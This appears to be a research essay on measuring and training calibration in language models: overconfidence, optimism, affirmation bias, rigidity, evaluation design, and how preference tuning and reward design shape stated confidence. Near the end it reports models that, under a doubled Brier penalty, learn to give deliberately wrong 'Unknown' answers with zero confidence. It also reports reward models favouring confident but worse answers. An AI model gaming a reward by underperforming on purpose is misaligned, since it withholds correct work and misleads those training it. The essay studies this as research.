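When Gemma was 75% confident in an answer, it usually deferred to an adviser that the prompt had described as no better than a coin flip. Higher confidence made Gemma less likely to defer, as it should, but it needed much more confidence to keep an answer than Bayes' rule would require.

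Even when Gemma could see its first answer, it still overreacted to opposing advice, which Kumaran and colleagues found had twice the effect it should have had after they subtracted the boost in confidence from seeing the answer. The boost and the overreaction partly offset each other. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was on average 30 points too low if the answer was hidden and 8.6 points too high if it was visible. These are only signed averages, but they suggest that Gemma's confidence was more accurate when the answer was visible, even though it looked stubborn in that condition.

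GPT-4o showed both effects. The reasoning model o1-preview also kept its answer more often when that answer was visible, but its token probabilities weren't available for the comparison with Bayes' rule. These are old models, and the advice was a single letter with an accuracy figure attached, so current models might respond differently to a reasoned objection. The results also conflict with Schubert and colleagues' finding that Claude v1.3 learned too little from slot-machine payouts that were evidence against its choice. Payouts and advice are different kinds of evidence, and a model may follow opposing advice but give too little weight to a poor payout.

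Even in the visible condition, it isn't clear that confidence caused the resistance to correction. Showing Gemma its own answer may have raised its confidence, which then made it less likely to switch. Or it may have had each effect separately, in which case lowering Gemma's confidence would not make it more likely to switch.

### Causal links between the two errors

A direct test would change a model's confidence and then measure how it revises its answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, changed the confidence of Gemma 3 27B. Adding a high-confidence direction to the model's activations made it decline fewer questions, and adding the opposite direction made it decline more. Confidence can therefore affect whether a model answers, but the experiment did not test revision, because the model received no new evidence.

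In one comparison in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), training lowered the confidence that all three models stated on a nine-point scale, by 2.3 to 2.5 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.4 points in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Llama then changed its answers after pushback 19 to 23 percentage points more often, but the other two did so only about 1 percentage point more often. Lower confidence was evidently not enough to make those two much more likely to change their answers. It may not explain Llama's change either, because the same training made Llama more inclined to stop work after being told that it was wrong.

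The original argument does hold for one kind of overconfidence, which is overprecision about a rate. Suppose a coding agent has seen four of its patches work and four fail, but treats this as if it had seen 32 of each. Its forecast for the next patch is still 50%, which may be perfectly calibrated. But its 90% range for the number of successes in the next 100 patches would be too narrow, running from about 37 to 63 instead of roughly 24 to 76. It will also learn too slowly from each new result, because it weighs that result against 64 earlier ones instead of 8. Here the excess certainty and the rigidity are the same mistake. An evaluator could check for it by asking for a range and then measuring the belief weight, but not by asking how confident the agent is in a single answer.

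Rigidity can also cause overconfidence. The under-updating agent described earlier starts with a well-calibrated forecast of 70% but moves it only half as far as it should after each test. It ends up 16 points overconfident after failures and 10 points underconfident after passes. These errors cancel over all its forecasts, but a coding agent spends much of its time on patches that have just failed. An evaluator who looked only at forecasts made after failures would find the agent clearly overconfident. A recalibration map fitted to its forecasts from before the tests would change nothing, because those forecasts were already well calibrated.

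## Why single scores mix the three errors, and a test that separates them

Four design faults make the errors hard to tell apart. A study may collect forecasts at only one point in time, such as after failures. It may ask only about good outcomes or only about bad ones, as most studies of self-predicted success do. It may word each question in only one way. Or it may name a score after a human bias without testing other explanations for the score.

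Wording can have a large effect. The yes-or-no wording that lowered GPT-4o's acceptance of an option in Braun's English legal tasks raised it in German, from 17% to 37%. The German questions all came from one task, so the language may not be the cause. Answer format also matters. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a critique of a benchmark for excessive agreement with users, cites work in which switching from multiple choice to open answers changed measured safety by 5 to 20 percentage points.

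Averages can hide these effects. A model that answers "yes" to everything gets half of a balanced yes-or-no test right, which looks like weak ability. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* avoids this by calculating accuracy separately for questions whose right answer is "yes" and questions where it is "no", then taking the lower figure, which is zero for a model that always answers "yes".

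The benchmark *CogBias* (2026) uses "cognitive bias" for behaviour that resembles a human bias, without claiming that the cause is the same. This definition is sensible, but the familiar name still encourages people to assume the familiar cause. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) recounts a study that gave GPT-3.5 classic tests of human biases. Many of the model's wrong answers came from mistakes such as faulty arithmetic and differed from the answers that the biases predict.

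### Stable risk-taking in a gambling study

*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026) had GPT-4.1 play slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person. The rich character had $10,000 and instructions to preserve it, while the poor one had $50 and instructions to "take calculated risks". One machine paid out 50% of the time and another 35%, while the third started at 40% and paid out more often after losses. The model had no information about these payout rates. In each of up to 50 rounds, it decided whether to play, chose a bet and rated several things from 0 to 100, including the risk and the machine's fairness.

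The rich character usually stopped after one round, while the poor one played 37 on average. The poor character's risk ratings hardly changed with the round number (rank correlation 0.032). Dubedy subtracts this correlation from 1 to get a "belief rigidity" score of 0.968 and concludes that the model rarely revises its assessment of risk, whatever happens.

A fixed taste for risk would look the same, because a gambler who learned perfectly from every round but was told to take risks might also keep playing. The ratings may not describe a belief about the machine. The poor character bet an average of 13.5% of its starting money each round, which is risky on any of the three machines, so a steady rating of about 65 could be reasonable. Dubedy is right that the model's behaviour went beyond its instructions, since the prompt didn't specify how long to play, but this doesn't show that beliefs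 kept the model playing.

The score also has a more basic problem. It relies on the number of the round, which isn't evidence about a machine's win rate. Suppose an ideal learner plays the 50% machine and starts with a guess of 50%. Its estimate rises after wins and falls after losses but has no overall trend, so it would get a rigidity score close to 1.

The fairness ratings suggest that GPT-4.1 learned something. They averaged 60 on the 50% machine and 54 on the 35% machine. The prompts didn't describe the machines, so most of the gap presumably comes from the wins and losses. The gap is small, but the evidence was weak too. After ten rounds on the worse machine, a typical record is only about 1.6 times as likely under a 35% chance of winning as under a 50% chance, and after 37 rounds about 5 times as likely. To find out whether the model revised its view too little, Dubedy would have had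 to ask it for the probability of a win and compare each answer with the probability given by Bayes' rule.

Some evidence suggests that models do have stable attitudes to risk. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, had six models rate the danger of a situation and then choose how cautiously to act. The tasks were flying a drone, sorting hospital patients by urgency and investing money. By comparing choices at the same level of perceived danger, they separated what a model believed from how much risk it accepted. Five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with drones and the most cautious in the other two. Perfect agreement among five models after leaving out the exception isn't strong evidence of a general trait, but the gambling study needed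 this way of separating beliefs from risk tolerance.

Another approach is to fit a learning model with separate terms for taste and learning. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, did this with Llama-3.3-70B agents that looked for food at nine locations. Location 1 gave 1 point, location 2 gave 4, and so on up to 81 at location 9. A predator attacked more often at the higher-numbered locations, and each attack took away 10 points. The agents had to learn the chance of an attack from experience.

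A persona that favoured bold options had a fitted taste for risk of 1.40, where 1 is neutral, compared with 0.33 for the most cautious of the three personas in the main experiment. Its fitted learning rate was also lower, at 0.45 compared with 0.94. Boldness may have slowed learning, but it is hard to infer from the persona's choices how much it learned. With 81 points to gain and 10 to lose, an agent that likes risk will go far forward under almost any belief about the predator.

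Two even more cautious personas show the same problem at the opposite extreme. They chose location 1 on every trial, and their fitted learning rate was zero. This doesn't show that they ignored the predator, because a learning rate can't be estimated from choices that never vary. Asking each agent to estimate the chance of an attack would have helped in both cases.

A model's actions can suggest that it updates its beliefs too little when it actually updates them too much. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), five frontier models chose experiments in batches, for example to find a better protein or catalyst. The models kept choosing candidates close to those they had already tested, but the beliefs that a judge model extracted from their reasoning changed too much in response to new data. The models stated an intention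 to explore in 92% of their reasoning traces. Removing the record of past experiments from the prompt restored exploration, so Akke and colleagues attribute the repeated choice of similar candidates to a tendency to stay near whatever is in the context.

### A design that crosses valence, likelihood, wording and evidence

A better test varies each of these things separately. Suppose a company has records of many old patches, in two pools. In one pool, mostly small fixes to single files, 70% of the patches worked. In the other, mostly changes across many files, 30% worked. The model sees each patch but not these rates. Other programmers wrote the patches, so the model isn't judging its own work.

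The model estimates the chance that a patch works and, in a separate session, the chance that the same patch doesn't work. It then sees the result of a quick check that 80% of working patches and 20% of broken ones pass. The prompt states both rates, so the model doesn't have to estimate how strong the evidence is. The likelihood ratio is 4 for a pass and 1/4 for a failure. The evaluator can show a pass in one copy of the conversation and a failure in another, because the correct revision doesn't depend on whether the patch works.

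The table gives the average estimates of five invented models before the check.

| Model | "Works", 70% pool | "Works", 30% pool | "Doesn't work", 70% pool | "Doesn't work", 30% pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 70% | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Optimistic | 80% | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Overconfident | 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Affirming | 80% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Rigid | 70% | 30% | 30% | 70% |

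After the check, the rigid model repeats its estimate. The other four revise their own estimates by Bayes' rule.

Four scores then separate the models. Valence bias and affirmation bias use the earlier formulas, with "works" as the good outcome and "doesn't work" as the bad one. Confidence is the higher of the probabilities a model gives to the two outcomes. All five models favour the right outcome 70% of the time in both pools, so their accuracy is 0.70. The two bias scores and confidence use only the estimates from before the check, while the update ratio compares the estimates before and after it.

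| Model | Valence bias | Confidence minus accuracy | Affirmation bias | Update ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Optimistic | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overconfident | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| Affirming | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Rigid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The optimistic model's confidence gap is zero because two errors cancel. In the 70% pool, it gives patches an 80% chance of working, 10 points too high. In the 30% pool, it gives them a 60% chance of not working, 10 points too low. The affirming model gives the same estimates for "works", but it also overestimates "doesn't work" by 10 points, so its valence bias is zero.

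Real models will often have several errors at once. Suppose a model gives "works" a probability of 90% in the first pool and 30% in the second, and gives "doesn't work" 20% in the first and 80% in the second. Its average error is +10 points for "works" and zero for "doesn't work", so valence bias and affirmation bias are both 0.05. Its average confidence is 80%, 10 points above its accuracy.

The scores are harder to separate when a bias is large enough to push an estimate past 50%. A model that gives "works" a probability of 95% in the 70% pool and 55% in the 30% pool is 25 points too optimistic in both. Its confidence is also 25 points above its accuracy, because it expects most patches in the 30% pool to work. Looking at the pools separately distinguishes the two errors, because optimism raises the estimates for "works" in both pools, while overconfidence raises them in the 70% pool and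 lowers them in the 30% pool.

Patches alone also can't show that the model favours good outcomes, because it might overestimate how often any software works, wanted or not. The evaluator could add malicious programs that the user hopes won't run. An optimistic model would underestimate how often these programs run, while one that overrates software in general would overestimate it.

Chance variation in how many patches work also limits precision. With 200 independent patches from each pool, the resulting 95% margin of error is about 4.5 points either way for both valence bias and the confidence gap, which is small enough to detect the 10-point optimism in the example. Affirmation bias and the update ratio don't depend on which patches worked, so measuring them usually takes far fewer patches.

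### How the errors become confused when a part is missing

On the 70% pool alone, the optimistic model is 80% confident and 70% accurate, so it looks overconfident by 10 points. On the same pool, the overconfident model appears to have a valence bias of 20 points, twice that of the optimistic model. On the 30% pool alone, the optimistic model looks underconfident and the overconfident model looks pessimistic.

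If we ask only for the chance that a patch works, the optimistic and affirming models give the same answers, 80% and 40%, so affirmation bias looks like optimism. If we ask only for the chance that it doesn't work, the affirming model looks pessimistic instead. Testing more patches can't fix this, because telling the two models apart requires both wordings.

Without the check, the rigid model looks the same as the calibrated one. If the evaluator collects forecasts only after failed checks, the rigid model looks very optimistic. Bayes' rule lowers a forecast of 70% to 37% and one of 30% to 10%, but the rigid model still answers 70% and 30%. Its estimates of "works" are 33 and 20 points too high, or 27 on average, and its estimates of "doesn't work" are too low by the same amounts. If the evaluator used only passed checks, the model would look 27 points too pessimistic on average.

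Recording the model's estimates before and after a failed check would show that they hadn't changed. But the evaluator still couldn't tell whether the model ignores all evidence or only bad news, and so needs separate update ratios for good and bad news.

Evaluators also need to know how strong the news is. Cho and Koshiyama added one sentence to their scenarios, for example that a company's founder had ten years' experience in the industry or had never run a start-up. Forecasts for the favourable and unfavourable versions differed by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet. The models clearly responded to the sentence, but nobody knows how much ten years' experience should change the forecast, so we can't tell from these figures whether the models adjusted too much or too little.

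### Controls for inability, noise and scale limits

A model can fail the test for reasons unrelated to these errors, such as being unable to do the calculation. The evaluator can check this by giving the model a starting probability and the two pass rates, then asking for the revised probability as an arithmetic problem. If the model gets this right but doesn't revise its own forecast, inability is an unlikely explanation. An update ratio near zero isn't good evidence of rigidity if the model gets the arithmetic wrong.

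The answer format needs a similar check. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 21% required a specific output format, which can be difficult in itself. It recommends testing the ability to follow the format separately and letting models retry. In one extreme case, Cho and Koshiyama could extract usable estimates from only 11% of the answers by the base version of Mistral-Small-24B. A bias score based on that 11% may be a poor guide to how the model would have answered the rest.

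Noise is another problem. Repeating some questions with no new evidence would measure it. If a model's estimates typically vary by 5 points, a single update ratio in the example has a typical error of about 0.23. Averaging over 25 patches reduces that to about 0.05 if the errors are independent.

Averaging doesn't remove every effect of noise. Some tests, such as the Martingale Score, look for a relationship between a model's starting belief and its next change. If a starting estimate is too high by chance, the next estimate will probably be lower, so the model seems to retreat from its earlier view. Akke and colleagues point out that this makes a perfectly rational model look as if it overreacts to evidence. If true beliefs vary between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the stated ones have random errors of 5 points, the expected slope for a rational model is

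$$-\frac{5^2}{20^2+5^2}\approx-0.06$$

instead of zero. A model with real entrenchment and a true slope of +0.06 would then appear to have no entrenchment at all. Akke and colleagues corrected for this before concluding that their models overreacted.

The limits of the answer scale can make a model look rigid. Suppose a model is 95% sure that a patch works, and the patch passes the check. The correct new estimate is 98.7%. If the model answers only in multiples of five, it must choose either 95%, which gives an update ratio of zero, or 100%, where the log-odds are infinite. Pools with rates of 70% and 30% leave room for estimates to move in both directions.

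Some models hardly vary their stated confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave seven small chat models 524 trivia questions and asked for their confidence from 0 to 100. None passed a screen that tests whether these numbers contain enough information about individual answers to be worth interpreting. A scale with ten named categories didn't help. Cacioli notes that the models may still represent uncertainty internally, so the failure may lie in how they report it. According to *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026), none of the earlier studies it reviews on models' knowledge of their own accuracy ran such a screen first. A model that states 95% confidence in every answer should get no rigidity score from stated probabilities, but it might still get a useful one from token probabilities or choices.

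### Campbell and Fiske's check on what a score measures

Even a carefully designed score may depend more on the method than on the error it is named after. In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. Bean and colleagues found that only about half of the benchmarks they reviewed came with any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Their recommendations include defining what is being measured, measuring its components separately and including variations in wording.

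*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced a standard way to check construct validity. The researcher measures several traits, each with several methods, and correlates every pair of measures. Different measures of the same trait should correlate, and more strongly than measures of different traits do, even those that share a method.

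One example comes from a 1930s study of schoolchildren, which measured courtesy, honesty and other traits by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. The ratings of courtesy and honesty had a correlation of 0.74, while the two measures of courtesy had a correlation of only 0.13. The ratings apparently reflected a general opinion of each child much more than the child's courtesy or honesty, though the word-association test was also unreliable.

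Campbell and Fiske set out four requirements:

- Measures of the same trait by different methods should have a correlation clearly above zero.
- That correlation should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods.
- It should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
- The traits should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses.

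For language models, the traits would be optimism, overconfidence, affirmation bias and rigidity. The methods could be stated probabilities, bets and the share of answers in repeated sampling. If, across many models, optimism in stated probabilities correlates at 0.6 with optimism in bets but at 0.8 with overconfidence in stated probabilities, the scores may mostly reflect how each model uses the probability scale.

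Agreement between similar methods is much weaker evidence. Campbell and Fiske call this agreement reliability, and reserve validity for agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Cho and Koshiyama's scores kept the same sign when they changed the prompt or the temperature, and varied little between languages. Every version used the same Skew formula, so these checks show that the score is reliable but can't show that it measures optimism.

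Campbell and Fiske observe that some researchers treat a tendency to agree with questions as a nuisance, while others study it. In the crossed design, the evaluator has to remove this affirmation bias to measure optimism, but also reports it as a score.

Applying the method to language models shows why the first requirement isn't enough. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) tested whether models that play a character express six personality traits consistently across methods. Of 360 tests, 99% met the first requirement, that different methods of measuring the same trait agree, but only 68% met the first three requirements together. Creative imagination did particularly badly. Its measures agreed more with one another than with measures of other traits by the same method in only 18% of tests.

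Measures of confidence may not agree well enough to combine. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, agreement across repeated samples and probes of the models' activations. The three didn't behave like interchangeable measures of one quantity. Agreement across samples had about twice the resolution of stated confidence but took about ten times as much computation. Evaluators who find overconfidence with one of these methods should therefore report which one they used.

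Model size complicates comparisons between models. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that when researchers use statistical models designed for people to extract general abilities from benchmark scores, those abilities are often proxies for size. Similarly, if larger models are both better calibrated and better at revising forecasts, overconfidence and rigidity will be correlated across models even if neither causes the other. Kearns addresses this by including size in the statistical model. An evaluator with less data could compare models of similar size, or control for size when correlating the scores.

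The number of models is also a limit. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) built a matrix of this kind from 25 models. Even with 25 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.75, and models from one developer are hardly independent. A matrix of that size could reveal a measure that fails badly, like the classmates' ratings of courtesy, but it would often be too imprecise to show whether two measures of optimism agree slightly more with each other than with a measure of overconfidence.

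## How training could make models overconfident

The usual explanation for overconfidence in chat models is preference tuning. On this account, a base model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy. The reward model, which stands in for human judges, scores confident answers higher whether or not they are correct, and the language model learns to be confident because this raises its score. Each step has some evidence, but the evidence for the first comes from token probabilities, and most of the evidence for the other two comes from stated confidence.

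### Confidence before tuning

Pretraining favours calibrated token probabilities. If answer A follows a certain kind of question 60% of the time in the training text, the model's prediction error is lowest when it gives A a probability of 60%. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

That result has held up fairly well. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six more recent base models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the calibration error of their token probabilities averaged 0.06. The finished versions averaged 0.22 in the chat format. Removing that format lowered their error by only about 0.03, so most of the increase came from the training.

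The same base models were much worse calibrated when they stated their confidence as percentages, with an average calibration error of 0.39. Some of that error comes from the test, in which three of every four answers were wrong. But the problem also appears when a base model judges only its own answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several passages. The model got 40% right and its calibration error was 0.53, so it must have stated about 93% confidence on average. Pretraining teaches a model to write the percentages that people write, without tying them to the model's own accuracy.

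Preference tuning therefore can't be the original source of overconfidence in stated percentages, although it may make that overconfidence worse. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' test, the average error of the stated percentages rose from 0.39 in the base models to 0.61 in the finished models.

### What reward models prefer

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested the second step directly. They took pairs of responses, one labelled better than the other, and added a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each. When they gave reward models the same response with a score of 7 to 10 and with a score of 0 to 3, the models consistently gave a higher reward to the high-confidence version. This is sensible for good responses, but the reward models did it for bad ones too. When the worse response had the high score and the better one had the low score, the reward models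 rated the worse response above the better one much more often than they did without scores.

This tested an added number, so it doesn't establish that reward models favour confident wording. Leng and colleagues note that the data used to train reward models rarely include confidence scores, and the preference could be a quirk of how these models handle unfamiliar input.

For the third step, they compared preference-tuned models with the same models after supervised fine-tuning only. The preference-tuned models gave scores near the top of the scale much more often. In their own training runs on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, preference tuning also made calibration and discrimination worse.

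However, the prompts in their ordinary run never asked for a confidence score, so the reward model had little chance to reward high ones. Something else must have raised the scores, perhaps a preference for confident wording that carried over to numbers. Two other runs are more informative because they differed only in the reward model. Both included prompts that asked for a score, but one used the ordinary reward model and the other used a version retrained to prefer high scores on good responses and low scores on bad ones. The run with the retrained version produced better calibration, so the reward model's preferences evidently do affect stated confidence, at least in models of this size.

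If seeking approval makes a model more confident, rewarding it for agreeing with users might do so too. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The reward was +1 for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt and −1 for contradicting it, plus up to 0.5 for words that express certainty. The calibration error of the model's token probabilities rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.38).

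The results showed no collapse, despite the paper's title. The sample of 1,000 questions was too small to rule out an increase of two or three points, and the model may have resisted the training, since it corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts before training. The test also measured the probabilities of the letters A to D, while the training rewarded agreement and words that sound certain, so the model could have started to state more confidence without the test detecting it.

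### A reward for being right

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has no judge to impress. Suppose a model's answer has a chance *p* of being right, and the model states a confidence *c*. If it earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is

$$p\times 1+(1-p)\times 0=p$$

The stated confidence *c* doesn't appear, so the model earns the same whether it claims 10% or 100%. Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier score as a penalty, and the expected reward becomes

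$$p-\bigl[p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2\bigr]=p^2-(c-p)^2$$

The average score is highest when the model's stated confidence, *c*, equals its chance of being right, *p*. With a 60% chance of being right, a model that claims 100% scores 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20 on average, while one that claims 60% scores 0.36. Giving its best answer still raises the model's score, because a model that states *c* = *p* averages *p*², which rises with *p*.

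The correctness reward doesn't penalise overconfidence, but that doesn't mean it encourages it. Suppose a model gives the same right answer many times, stating 70% confidence in half of its attempts and 95% in the other half. Every attempt earns 1, so training on average favours neither number. The reward does encourage guessing, since a wrong guess scores no lower than "I don't know", but a model can guess and say that it is guessing.

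Training with a correctness reward can raise a model's stated confidence. After Damani and colleagues trained their base model this way on HotpotQA, it got 63% right, with a calibration error and a Brier score of 0.37 each and a discrimination score of 0.50. A model with that accuracy that stated 100% confidence every time would get exactly those figures. Stated confidence was about 93% before training, and the model never had to state a confidence during training, so the increase must be a side effect of other changes. The model may have learned to reason more assertively and then taken its own reasoning as grounds for certainty, but the experiment doesn't test this.

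In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) did ask the model to state its confidence during training. With a reward for correct answers, the average stated confidence of their 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems rose from 95% to 99%. In both experiments, the model's confidence was already near the top of the scale when training began.

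### Why token probabilities sharpen

The correctness reward is not indifferent to token probabilities. Take a kind of question to which A is the right answer 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and suppose the model can't tell which case it is facing. If it answers A with probability *q*, its expected reward is

$$0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q$$

The best policy is to answer A every time, which gives an average reward of 0.60. Answering A 60% of the time would give only 0.52. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the token probability of A towards 100%, although A is right only 60% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on the same cases would leave it at 60%, for the same reason that pretraining does. After reinforcement learning, the token probability shows which answer the model has learned to give, but may indicate little about how likely that answer is to be right.

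Ma, Wen and colleagues extend the argument to whole written solutions in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (March 2026). The expected reward is the total probability that the model gives to correct solutions, and they conclude that the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct solution. Their proof shows only that no policy does better. A model that divides all its probability equally between two correct solutions gets the same expected reward.

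Training still makes concentration likely. Under GRPO, a correct solution that happens to appear more often than others in one batch gets more reinforcement, so it will probably appear more often in the next. Small accidental leads can grow this way until one solution displaces the others.

Near-certainty is justified when a model has the correct solution to a training question, but it becomes overconfidence when it carries over to new questions on which the model's most probable answer is wrong. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on other mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2024. The model's average confidence rose from 0.88 to above 0.98, and a calibration error that counts only overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They define confidence as the product of all token probabilities in a response. That product would normally be tiny for a long solution, so the published figures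 probably involve some averaging or cover only part of the response.

### Comparisons of training methods

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained copies of Qwen3-4B on the same data using supervised fine-tuning, GRPO or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which tunes a model on preferences without a reward model. For questions with fixed options, they measured the token probability of the chosen option. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and measured the probability of "Yes". The table shows averages over seven sets of questions.

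| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Calibration error fell under all three methods, and the only score that got worse was DPO's discrimination, although according to the abstract both GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability". The starting model had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows the effect of adding more.

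Supervised fine-tuning succeeded, but its training data included examples in which the model had to judge whether an answer was correct, with the right verdict attached. The method therefore trained the same "Yes" probability that the test later measured. Ordinary fine-tuning on well-written answers has no such examples and may not calibrate a model nearly as well.

The results on trivia questions closely fit the argument about sharpening. GRPO rewarded the model for correctly saying "Yes" or "No" about whether its own answers were right, so its best policy was to say "Yes" whenever an answer was more likely right than wrong. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers by confidence into ten equal groups. After GRPO, the fifth group was right 44% of the time and had an average confidence of 1%, while the sixth was right 67% of the time and had an average confidence of 96%. Average confidence on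 these questions fell from 72% to 50%, slightly below the accuracy of 54%. Sharpening had made the model too sure both that its better answers were right and that its weaker ones were wrong.

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (January 2026), Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues reported similar experiments on three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the probability of the token that gives the model's final decision, such as "B" or "Unsafe". On a set of common-sense questions, GRPO lowered the largest model's calibration error only from 16.8 to 14.8 points, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 6.0.

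They also explain why GRPO changed so little. Before training, 95% to nearly 100% of the answers they sampled had a decision token with probability above 0.99. GRPO can only reinforce what a model produces, and the models produced almost no answers with moderate confidence. In another test, they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning that supported a different option. The model switched to that option in 92% to 100% of cases, again with confidence close to 1. The final token seems to copy the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability reflects how clear the conclusion was rather than how likely it was to be true.

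However, that finding weakens their comparison, because the supervised models learned to give the decision straight away, while the GRPO models reasoned first. If reasoning drives the last token's probability to 1, some of the advantage of supervised fine-tuning may come from leaving the reasoning out.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates overconfidence or preserves it

Ma and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes overconfidence worse, while Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that it leaves an overconfident model equally overconfident. Much of the disagreement disappears when accuracy and average confidence are listed separately, as they are in the table, which covers models trained with a reward for correctness alone. For Damani and colleagues and for Yaldiz and colleagues, average confidence is estimated as accuracy plus calibration error, which is a good approximation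 when nearly all the calibration errors are overestimates.

| Experiment | Kind of confidence | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | Stated | 40% → 63% | 93% → 100% |
| Tan and colleagues, mathematics | Stated | 25% → 67% | 95% → 99% |
| Xie and colleagues, common sense | Token | 78% → 80% | 98% → 99% |
| Yaldiz and colleagues, common sense, 8B | Token | 81% → 84% | 97% → 99% |

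Confidence rose a little in every case and accuracy rose by more, so calibration error fell. The extra confidence is easier to see when accuracy stays the same. On six sets of questions unlike its training data, Damani and colleagues' model was about as accurate after training as before (54% against 53%), but its calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

These models had little room to become more confident. The model that Ma and colleagues trained started lower, at 0.88, and gained about 10 points. So reinforcement learning for correctness probably does add confidence, but most experiments start with confidence too high to show how much. A clearer test would be to train a base model with well-calibrated token probabilities using GRPO alone, and record token probability and stated confidence at intervals.

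### Rewards for calibrated confidence

In Damani and colleagues' experiment, adding the Brier penalty cut the calibration error of stated confidence on HotpotQA to 0.03, compared with 0.37 under the correctness reward alone, and accuracy was almost the same (62% against 63%). Discrimination rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so the model had learned something about which answers were wrong and hadn't just lowered all its confidence scores. That is plausible, because the activations of small models contain information about accuracy that their stated confidence leaves out. On unfamiliar questions, the calibration error was still high at 0.21, but less than half of the 0.46 under the correctness reward. A separate model trained to grade the answers was almost as well calibrated on these questions (0.24) but discriminated less well (0.58 against 0.68).

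If the Brier penalty counts double, a model that accurately reports its chance *p* of being right scores 2*p*² − *p* on average, which is negative when *p* is below one half. The model would then do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which scores zero. Tan and colleagues found that models learn to do this. With the double penalty, accuracy on the hard questions in one set fell from 21% to 10%, and on a set of difficult mathematics problems it fell to almost zero. Some of the responses were simply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With no reward for correctness, only the Brier penalty, accuracy was near zero on every set.

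Tan and colleagues also designed a range of rewards. For all except the correctness reward, a model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence equals its true chance of being right, but some penalise overconfidence less than underconfidence, and others do the opposite. For a stated confidence *c*, the reward at the underconfident end of the range is *c* for a right answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, claiming 80% lowers its expected reward by 0.077, while claiming 40% lowers it by 0.038. The table gives the results for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, where accuracy was 67% or 68% in every run.

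| Reward, from the overconfident end to the underconfident end | Average confidence minus accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Correctness only | +31.7 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | +18.3 |
| Overconfidence-4 | +3.8 |
| Overconfidence-1 | +1.5 |
| Correctness with Brier penalty | +2.4 |
| Underconfidence-1 | +1.9 |
| Underconfidence-4 | −4.2 |
| Brier-log hybrid | +0.5 |

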